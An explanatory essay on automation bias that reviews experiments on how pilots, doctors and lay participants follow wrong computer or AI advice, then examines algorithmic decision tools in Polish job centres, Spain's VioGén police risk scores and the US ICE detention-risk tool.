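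Professional pilots made a similar mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), experimenters reminded pilots before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the computer falsely announced a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. Asking staff is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check a computer's advice.

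### Why people check reliable systems less

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the results mainly in terms of attention. Complacency, or insufficient monitoring of a machine, occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and both depend on the person, the situation and the automation.

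The machine's past reliability matters because it affects how worthwhile a check seems. Suppose the welfare clerk handles 400 files a month and the program is wrong about 1% of them:

1. A full check takes ten minutes, and 99 checks in 100 find nothing. If the program were wrong about 10% of files, each check would be ten times as likely to find an error.
2. The clerk starts to check only one file in ten. The program still makes four errors a month, but the clerk now finds one about every two and a half months.
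3. The errors that the clerk misses look just like correct recommendations. After ten months, the clerk has seen four errors in 4,000 files, although there were 40.
4. The clerk now works through 40 files a month from scratch, compared with 400 before the program arrived. With less practice, the clerk checks more slowly and misses more, so checking seems even less worthwhile.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Skitka found that students followed the aid without overestimating its reliability. They thought it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They did no better with the joystick than the unaided students, so the aid had not visibly freed their attention for other work. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation doesn't show that the feeling caused the errors.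 On lost practice, the trade magazine Medical Economics reports declining skills among endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Less checking does not always lead to more mistakes. If the program is wrong about 10% of the 400 files and the clerk catches 80% of its errors, eight get through each month. If it is wrong about 1% and the clerk catches only a tenth of its errors, between three and four get through. The danger is that the program could get worse after the clerk has started checking less, perhaps because it handles a new kind of application badly. If its error rate returned to 10% and the clerk still caught only a tenth, 36 errors a month would get through.

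### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. Medicine was the most common field. In two medical studies, experience gave some protection against wrong automated advice, but even specialists lost much of their accuracy. When 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. When 30 doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from about 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

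These systems gave a short answer, such as a rating or a diagnosis, whereas a language model can also supply a fluent argument for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

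Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the altered set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the altered set.

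If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so that average includes doctors who never saw the bad advice. Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show how much worse the doctors in the altered group did than they would have done alone. It compared good advice with partly bad advice, and some of the gap comes from help that the altered group did not get.

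### Warnings, training and other remedies

A warning is the easiest remedy to implement. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of the same type. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

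| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | It can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
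| Third (243 people) | It can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who learned that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many errors as people who learned nothing about accuracy. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, after the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more often. People who learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct did not differ significantly from those who learned that 20% were wrong.

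The general warning cut errors from 30% to 17% in the second experiment, but only from 35% to 32% in the third. An institution that relies on such a message could therefore get a large benefit or almost none.

Some participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the AI was turned off. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings reduce this carry-over, but their third experiment is weak evidence for that. The unwarned group made significantly more of these errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

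Training about automation bias has also helped somewhat. In a second flight experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of six wrong ones on average. Those who learned that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students who also learned about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group.

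None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion is compatible with a one-third reduction, since even the best-trained students followed more than two out of six wrong instructions.

Institutions often remind staff that the final decision is theirs, but in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment with 93 people in which participants checked more when they were told about possible AI errors, but not when their responsibility was emphasized.

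Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. In one study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, 92 radiologists read mammograms, and some saw heat maps of the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The maps helped when the suggestion was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), Samu, Khan and colleagues reviewed 24 recent works and found that written explanations often raised trust without stopping people from following bad advice.

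A useful explanation makes an answer easier to check. Readers can quickly verify a route drawn through a difficult maze, but a paragraph on why the route is probably right gives them more reason to believe it without giving them much they can test. Romeo and Conti cite maze experiments with 731 people that suggest explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use.

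Changing the order of work seems more effective than most explanations. In a study of 199 people choosing substitute ingredients, some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These arrangements, which researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but participants found them more demanding and liked them less. An office that adopts them will therefore have to resist complaints from its staff and will lose some of the time the program was meant to save.

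In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct doctors' attention to the cases that needed it. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate and serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

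The gain is substantial for a cue that takes a second to read, but Qazi and colleagues tested errors that people had inserted. Other models may spot those errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves, and language models from different companies share many mistakes. A green light beside a shared mistake could make a doctor less likely to check it.

### Algorithm aversion

Other experiments found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. But in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather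 than a person. Professional forecasters in their experiments gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

Both findings could be correct if people trust an algorithm at first and distrust it after seeing it fail. Romeo and Conti cite a study of 116 people in which those who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses underestimated it. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten samples so that participants wouldn't lose trust in it immediately. The participants might have followed it less if it had made mistakes early on.

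*Medical Economics* reports that roughly 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Giving doctors access to the model did not significantly improve their scores, so they must have left much of its advantage unused.

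People's opinion of an algorithm may not predict whether they follow it. In one study from Romeo and Conti's review, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

Three other studies in the review found no automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, tended to accept recommendations that matched what they already believed. In one study, people saw algorithmic scores for teachers and decided whether to end their contracts. They were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one. The average adherence rate can hide such selective use, in which people use the recommendation mainly to justify what they already wanted to do.

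### Telling bias from sensible reliance

It is reasonable to rely on a better judge who is sometimes wrong. Suppose a clerk alone would decide 80% of cases correctly, a program is right in 90%, and the clerk cannot tell which cases the program gets wrong. The clerk's best policy is to accept every recommendation. But this clerk would get the worst possible score on a test that plants wrong recommendations and counts how many the clerk rejects.

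The flight students had less excuse, because they could have caught every false instruction by checking instruments they knew to be accurate. But checking took attention away from the joystick, and they still did better with the aid than without it. Vicente and Matute's third experiment provides stronger evidence of bias. Across all sample types, people working alone made errors on about 3% of samples, while the AI was wrong on about 17%. Unwarned participants who saw its recommendations made errors on about 6.5%, about twice as many. They relied on an AI that was less accurate than people working alone, in a task they could do easily, even though their average estimate of its error rate was quite accurate, at 19%.

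To distinguish bias from sensible reliance, a study has to measure what people would decide without the advice, and how they respond to right and wrong advice separately. It also has to establish what they could have checked, and at what cost. Suppose the clerk records a first answer in 100 cases before seeing the recommendation:

| Clerk's first answer | Recommendation | Cases | Clerk's final decision |
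|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 75 | Keeps the right answer in all 75 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Switches to the right answer in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Switches to the wrong answer in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 5 |

The clerk follows eight of the ten wrong recommendations but had already reached the same wrong answer in five of those cases. Automation bias therefore explains only three of the errors, in which the clerk gave up a right answer for the program's wrong one. In 12 other cases, the clerk corrected a wrong answer by following the program, and so finishes with 89 right answers instead of 80. The clerk overrides five recommendations, a rate of 5%, and three of those overrides are mistakes that come from relying too little on the program.

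Samu and colleagues describe measures that separate these failings. One, RAIR, looks at cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and gives the share in which the person switches, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. Another looks at cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and gives the share in which the person keeps their answer, here two out of five, or 40%.

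Asking people to record a first answer can change their behaviour, since it is a form of cognitive forcing. Romeo and Conti cite experiments in which people agreed with wrong AI assessments more often when they saw those assessments before forming their own view. A study that asks for first answers may therefore underestimate reliance in an office where the recommendation is already on the screen when the clerk opens the file. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the recommendation from a random group, but they then learn only the average effect, not which clerks changed their minds. Neither design can distinguish a clerk who studied a forged payslip and believed it from one who made the different mistake of never looking at it, but a log of the documents each clerk opened could.

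## Job centres in Poland and police risk scores in Spain

Participants in an experiment usually lose little by rejecting a computer's advice. Staff in a job centre or police station have to think about their supervisors, the people still waiting and what the file will show if something goes wrong. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a formula to divide unemployed people into three groups. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Staff reportedly accepted more than 96% of the results in Poland and about 95% in Spain.

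### Three profiles for the unemployed

When the Polish labour ministry began work on its formula in 2012, Poland had more than two million registered unemployed, and job centres could help few of them. In 2011, fewer than 13% received training, a subsidised job or similar support. The law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90% of the unemployed, which left local staff to choose among them. Job centres belonged to local government, so the ministry had little direct authority over these choices, but it could influence them through the software it developed.

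The system worked in four steps:

1. The software took eight answers from the person's registration record, including age, gender and education.
2. A caseworker interviewed the person and answered 16 more questions by choosing from fixed lists. The list of obstacles to returning to work had 22 options.
3. A hidden formula gave the answers between 0 and 8 points, with more points for answers that supposedly made someone harder to employ. It combined the points into two weighted totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to enter it.
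4. The software compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended one of three profiles.

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The shares below are official figures from *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions.

| Profile | Access to help | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 2–5% |
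| II | The widest range of training, counselling and subsidised work, with penalties for not cooperating | About two-thirds |
| III | No regular programmes, and special ones that few offices offered | About 30% |

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* puts the share of people whom the system formally excluded from most programmes at about a third.

The caseworker made the final decision and could change the profile, but only a change required a justification.

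The fixed lists also contained policy choices. One question was about what people would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the possible answers included working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude. A caseworker who recorded the answers faithfully and accepted the result applied these judgements without having made them.

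### Why caseworkers rarely overrode the formula

According to AlgorithmWatch, staff overrode just under 1 in 100 recommendations in early statistics. A later figure is below 4%. These figures don't conflict, since 1% is also below 4%, but they may describe different periods. The ministry evaluated the system separately for 2014, 2015 and 2016, and staff may have become more willing to correct it as they got to know it.

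The duty to justify only disagreement makes overriding more costly than accepting. Suppose that only two profiles are plausible, that the caseworker values a correct decision at *b*, and that an override costs *c* in time and worry. If the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, overriding it gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *b* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth the trouble only if

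*pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* > *c*, or *p* > ½ + *c*/(2*b*).

If overriding a recommendation is no burden, the caseworker does it whenever the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. If the burden equals half the value of a correct decision, the caseworker overrides only when more than 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Recommendations that the caseworker considers 50% to 75% likely to be wrong therefore stay in place.

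An office that requires written reasons for overrides could even out the burden by also asking for them in a random sample of acceptances, although busy staff might answer with stock phrases.

AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Practice also depended on local office culture, and in many places staff effectively let the computer decide, while in others they used its result as one part of a broader assessment.

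*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, found that caseworkers hesitated to override the formula even though they were critical of it. In *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. She identifies four kinds of influence on caseworkers' oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

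These findings suggest that the low override rate had causes other than automation bias, which may not have been the main one. A warning that computers make mistakes would do little to help a caseworker who already doubts the recommendation but has no time to justify overriding it. High adherence was not a sign of approval. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system.

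### Overrides hidden in the answers

Caseworkers could also change a recommendation before it appeared. They entered 16 of the 24 answers themselves, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted results to suit the jobseeker. They also avoided having to justify overriding the recommendation, because the official record showed it as accepted.

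Suppose a caseworker sees 1,000 people, openly overrides 30 profiles and changes another 100 by adjusting the answers. The recorded override rate is 3%, but in 13% of cases the final profile differs from the one the formula would have given without the caseworker's changes. A low override rate can therefore make a recommendation look more influential than it is if staff control the information that goes into it.

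It is unclear how often Polish caseworkers did this, partly because manipulation is hard to separate from interpretation. For one question, caseworkers had to choose a single main reason why the person had registered, even if there were several. Someone might want both a job and the free health insurance that came with registration. A sympathetic caseworker could honestly record the job as the main reason, and a suspicious one could honestly record the insurance.

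An auditor could have a second caseworker repeat a sample of interviews, or check whether unusually many scores fall just beyond a cut-off. Such bunching would suggest that people knew how to get the result they wanted. The ministry kept the formula secret to prevent jobseekers from manipulating it. After a court case, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, published the questions and scoring rules. AlgorithmWatch says this helped unemployed people understand the system and, in some cases, game it.

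### How the ministry changed the totals

Adjusted answers reduced the formula's influence on individual cases, but the ministry still chose the formula. It tuned the scoring on pilot data to put 20% of the unemployed in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. An internal report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". The ministry did not estimate each person's chance of finding work, although its regulation described profiling as an analysis of the person's situation and chances.

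In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the target to 15–70–15, which shrank each of the two outer groups by 5% of the total. It estimated that the new formula would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

The override figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum effect of the change. Suppose the recommendation switched for 10% of the unemployed, and staff overrode 1% of all recommendations before the change and 4% after it. Even if every override fell among the people whose recommendation switched, at least 10 − 1 − 4 = 5% of the unemployed would have ended up in a different recorded profile. This assumes that the early and later override figures cover the periods before and after the change, and that caseworkers did not adjust more answers in response to it.

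The new formula may have benefited many of these people. Profile II gave access to the most help, so enlarging it let more people apply for that help. It also exposed them to penalties, and it did not create more places on training courses. Caseworkers still signed each decision, but the ministry had decided roughly how many people would qualify.

The ministry did not fully control the result. In the official figures that AlgorithmWatch reports, the share of people in profile I was far below either target, and the share in profile III was higher than either. The pilot offices may have been unrepresentative, and adjusted answers may also have contributed. The ministry reported that the recommendations had made staff's decisions much more consistent, but AlgorithmWatch describes large differences between offices.

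Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018 on procedural grounds because parliament had let a minister decide what personal data the system could use, instead of specifying this in a statute. The ruling was not based on whether caseworkers had really reviewed the recommendations. The government then abolished the system in 2019.

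### How VioGén sets police protection

In Spain, a similar formula affects women's physical safety. By January 2025, police had used VioGén to make more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which contains the interior ministry's revised rules for the system.

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer completes a form about the couple. The 2019 version has 35 indicators, including death threats, extreme jealousy and the use of weapons. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains that a formula gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into a risk level. In the previous version, a total of 21.8 meant low risk and 21.9 meant medium risk.

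A risk level is a prediction, but each level carries compulsory police measures. An officer who accepts "medium" also accepts the protection that goes with it, so the level works as a recommendation. The table lists the main measures in 2018, taken from *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the Spanish interior ministry. The shares are from Eticas.

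| Risk level | Main police protection | Active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | Information about rights and advice on self-protection | 45.3% |
| Low | A 24-hour contact number and occasional calls | 41.8% |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace | 12.0% |
| High | Frequent patrols at her home and workplace | 0.8% |
| Extreme | Permanent protection | 0.02% |

The designers set the cut-offs so that few dangerous cases would fall in the lowest level, most serious cases would fall above medium, and the overall distribution would be in proportion to police resources. As in Poland, the capacity of the service influenced how many people the formula put in each group. Since resources were one of three aims, the evidence does not fully support Eticas's conclusion that the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the police have the resources to handle.

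In 2019 the ministry added a second formula to detect signs of lethal violence. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), the ministry's manual for officers, explains that this formula automatically checks cases that the first one rated medium or lower and raises some of their ratings. The software therefore makes some corrections that officers would otherwise have to make.

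### The 95% acceptance rate

After an officer completes the form, VioGén summarises the answers and prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the result. González Álvarez and colleagues report that officers agree about 95% of the time, citing a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who also contributed to their book. As in Poland, only officers who disagree have to give reasons, and they must also choose another risk level.

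The 95% figure is at least 12 years old, and the ministry has replaced the form several times since. Eticas repeated the figure in 2022 as a description of current practice, and in one passage wrote that 95% of officers left the score unchanged. This differs from 95% of scores staying unchanged, since an officer may accept most scores and raise a few. Eticas also cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic result when the COVID-19 pandemic increased their workload.

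Officers may now raise a risk level but not lower it. The 2020 manual and the 2025 instruction both state this rule, whereas the 2018 book says officers choose whichever level they consider most appropriate. The restriction makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than sending an unnecessary patrol. But it also makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because officers have to accept scores they think are too high and can't raise a score that is already "extreme".

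Raising a score also creates work. Under the 2018 measures, an officer who changed "low" to "medium" committed colleagues to patrolling, interviewing the woman in person and accompanying her to court if necessary. Accepting "low" required little more than phone calls.

Spanish officers, like Polish caseworkers, decide which answers to enter. González Álvarez and colleagues found that the reassessment form produced a somewhat different distribution of risk levels in use than in validation. This did not surprise them, because the specialised officers who complete most reassessments were using the system according to their own judgement and experience. Some of these officers may have been adjusting answers, though the difference could have other causes.

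Mistakes can also enter through the interview. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had to answer it while in shock soon after an attack. The women came from a survivors' network and were not a representative sample, but their accounts show why an officer needs to know whether the answers are right, as well as check the formula's result.

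### From the police score to the court

The police send VioGén's result to a judge and prosecutor in an automatic report that lists the indicators. If the system detects signs of potentially lethal violence, the report also recommends further assessment. A score that an officer accepted at the station then becomes evidence when the judge decides on measures such as a restraining order against the man.

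The second decision adds less protection against errors if the judge treats the officer's acceptance as independent confirmation. Suppose that officers and judges would each catch half of the wrongly low scores if they examined the cases independently. A quarter of the errors would then get past both. If the judge instead trusted every score that an officer had accepted, half of the errors would get through. Judges also receive other evidence, so the real effect could be much smaller.

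The court's decision also affects what the police do next. Under the 2025 rules, officers reassess medium, high and extreme cases after the first court decision on protection, as well as low-risk cases in which the court orders measures. They also manage low-risk cases differently depending on whether court measures are in force. A low score that makes a judge less likely to order protection can therefore also affect the later police response.

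Eticas explains that a protection order can lead to legal status for a woman without legal residence, but that she can face deportation proceedings if the court does not confirm the violence.

### Deaths among women rated low risk

In September 2020, Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay compensation over a miscalculated risk, a ruling that Estévez Mendoza discusses in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*. To look for a wider pattern, Eticas examined judicial records of women killed by partners or former partners. From 2009 to 2019, in the regions that used VioGén, 126 of these women had previously reported violence to the police, and 71 of the 126 had no protection order.

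Eticas had no access to the scores of these 71 women, so it inferred from their lack of a court order that VioGén had rated them as having low or no appreciable risk. Some of them may have had higher scores and not received an order for another reason. The other 55 women had an order and still died, so more protection might not have saved all 71.

Eticas also concluded that the system underrates the risk to women without children. Among the women killed, 6 of the 21 without children had a protection order, compared with 48 of the 100 with children. The first group is so small that the gap could easily be due to chance, and these figures also describe court orders rather than risk scores.

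Even a complete record of deaths among low-rated women would not by itself show that officers should have overridden more scores. In 2021, about 60,500 of the 69,500 active cases were in the two lowest risk levels. If 1 in 10,000 women at these levels were killed, compared with 5 in 10,000 at the higher levels, about six low-rated women would die, compared with four or five of the others. The low-rated group would have more deaths because it is much larger, even though each woman in it would face only a fifth of the risk.

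Officers could have prevented the six deaths only if they had been able to tell which women were in danger. If they had raised 6,000 of the low scores at random, they would have reached, on average, fewer than one of the six women, and increased the number of women who needed patrols by two-thirds.

A better formula would face the same difficulty. According to the developers' figures, reported by Eticas, the formula for detecting lethal violence flags 84% of the cases that end in homicide but also 40% of the others. In 70,000 cases with 20 killings, it would flag about 17 of the women who are later killed and about 28,000 other women.

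Police protection can also make the scores look worse than they are. If patrols prevent attacks on women rated high risk, fewer of those women die, and women rated low risk make up a larger share of the deaths. To show that officers should have overridden the scores more often, researchers would have to compare the files of low-rated women who died with those of similar women who were not harmed again. The files of the women who died would need to contain more warning signs that the form had missed and that an officer could have recognised at the time.

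### Whether the formula beats an officer's judgement

The ministry's main argument for the formula is that tens of thousands of assessors would otherwise judge risk in their own ways. A formula assigns the same score to the same answers, whichever officer is on duty. The developers built and validated the 2016 version on a sample of 3,907 cases, then checked it against 7,147 new reports from October and November of that year. González Álvarez and colleagues found that it still predicted further violence.

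These studies support the claim that the scores are informative, but they do not show that the formula predicts better than officers alone. Testing that would require ratings that officers made before seeing the formula's result. Eticas notes that most published research on VioGén comes from people who helped develop it or work for the ministry or police. It also cites researchers who argue that a control group would be unethical because it could leave women without protection. But officers could record their own rating first, and the police could then apply the higher of the two. No woman would get less protection than the formula recommended, and researchers would learn how often officers had seen a danger that the formula missed.

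The ministry signed its latest revision in January 2025, to take effect on 30 June. The revision abolished the "not appreciated" level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. In the instruction, the ministry acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the old label and later attacks on some women with that rating, which could be serious. The old level referred to the risk among the general population, while the new "low" level refers to the risk of an average woman among those who have suffered such violence. Officers therefore no longer have to endorse, and judges no longer have to read, a rating that implies a woman is in no particular danger.

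## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

Poland's labour ministry changed its formula quietly, so the effect can only be estimated roughly. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports immigrants, changed its software more abruptly. On 5 June 2017, it removed "release" from the possible recommendations, though its officers could still release people. The exact date makes the effect much easier to estimate.

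### Tool, officer and supervisor

When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it must decide whether to hold that person while the case continues. The law requires detention for some people. For the rest, officers consider whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond. ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013 to make these decisions more consistent. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) explains that the Obama administration also hoped the tool would nudge officers towards detaining fewer people.

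The process had four steps:

1. An officer filled in up to 178 fields about the person, including convictions, illnesses and family ties.
2. The software rated the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high.
3. It recommended detention, detention with the option of release on bond (a deposit), or release under supervision. In some cases it made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor.
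4. The officer agreed or disagreed, and supervisors reviewed the case. They could overrule both the officer and the tool, but an override required a written justification.

An ICE spokesperson told Vice in 2018 that deportation officers always make the final decision. But these officers answer to their supervisors, whereas a judge who sets bail is independent.

### Overrides that mostly led to detention

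The table covers decisions from July 2012 to December 2013. Its figures come from *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General, which audits agencies within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department.

| Recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Eligible for bond | Released | Override rate |
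|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 2% |
| Allow bond | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 72% |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 33% |
| None | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | – |

The inspector general reported an overall override rate of 21.9%, but that includes 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation, so there was nothing to override. Excluding those cases, the rate is 26.8%. Neither figure is close to the rate for any of the three recommendations, and neither shows that 87% of overrides made the outcome harsher.

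Officers and supervisors accepted nearly every recommendation to detain but rejected most recommendations to allow bond, usually in favour of detention. Automation bias does not easily explain this pattern, because it should make people accept lenient recommendations too. Many of those who accepted "detain" would probably have chosen it anyway. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, found that ICE had told supervisors during the rollout that they could override the tool to follow existing local policy on detention and bond.

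### How ICE fitted the tool to its officers

From January to August 2014, the override rate was 7.6%. ICE officials told the inspector general that they had reduced it by adjusting the tool's scoring and decision rules. They had compared recommendations with actual decisions for every crime category and flight-risk factor, then used the results to assess possible changes.

Koulish and Calvo quote a January 2014 memo in which ICE headquarters said the changes would bring the tool closer to "actual Detain/Release decisions" and reduce overrides. The new version put more weight on criminal records, so fewer people received a low danger rating. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE also changed the scores for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so some characteristics that had counted as low danger now counted as moderate.

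A low override rate can therefore mean that the tool was changed to match its users' decisions. But that change can also affect outcomes. Suppose the tool recommends bond for 100 people with a certain conviction, and officers allow it for 30 and detain 70. ICE then changes the recommendation to "detain", and officers follow it in 98 of 100 cases. The override rate falls from 70% to 2%, and 28 more people are detained. The tool now recommends the majority's practice to every officer, including those who used to allow bond.

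The inspector general objected that ICE was measuring whether the tool matched decisions that officers would already make. ICE did not evaluate, for example, how often people absconded when the tool had recommended their release, so it had little basis for judging whether the officers or the tool had been right. ICE replied that the tool's main purposes were consistency, transparency and alignment with ICE policies, and that some overrides were desirable.

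The new scoring probably does not account for the whole fall in overrides. Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. In the year after the November 2012 election, officers' rate of dissent fell from 30% to just over 15%, even though the version did not change. Officers may have got used to the tool, or the mix of cases may have changed. The 21.9% figure is an average that includes that decline, so overrides were probably already less common when ICE introduced the new scoring.

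Officers' disagreement also became more one-sided. In the 2012 version, they disagreed in about 33% of cases rated low danger and 18% of cases rated high danger. By 2016, those rates had fallen to about 20% and 2%.

Officers were also willing to reject the tool's ratings. On 26 September 2016, their union endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised tougher immigration enforcement. Officers dissented from an average of 26% of low danger ratings in the surrounding weeks, but from 53% two days after the endorsement. However, daily rates vary a lot, and Koulish and Calvo used a statistical model to attribute a much smaller change to the endorsement, and that change was barely statistically significant.

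Not all the changes made the tool harsher. In February 2015 ICE stopped counting minor offences, such as driving without a licence, as signs of danger. But the same revision replaced most of the flight-risk factors, such as community ties, with measures of the administration's enforcement priorities, such as how recently someone had entered the country. Koulish and Calvo argue that after this revision the tool could no longer measure the risks that are supposed to justify detention.

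### The change of June 2017

ICE said it modified the tool again to align its processes with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement, according to Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018). After 5 June 2017, the tool could either recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, so the headline slightly overstates the change. The tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten and made two-thirds fewer referrals than before.

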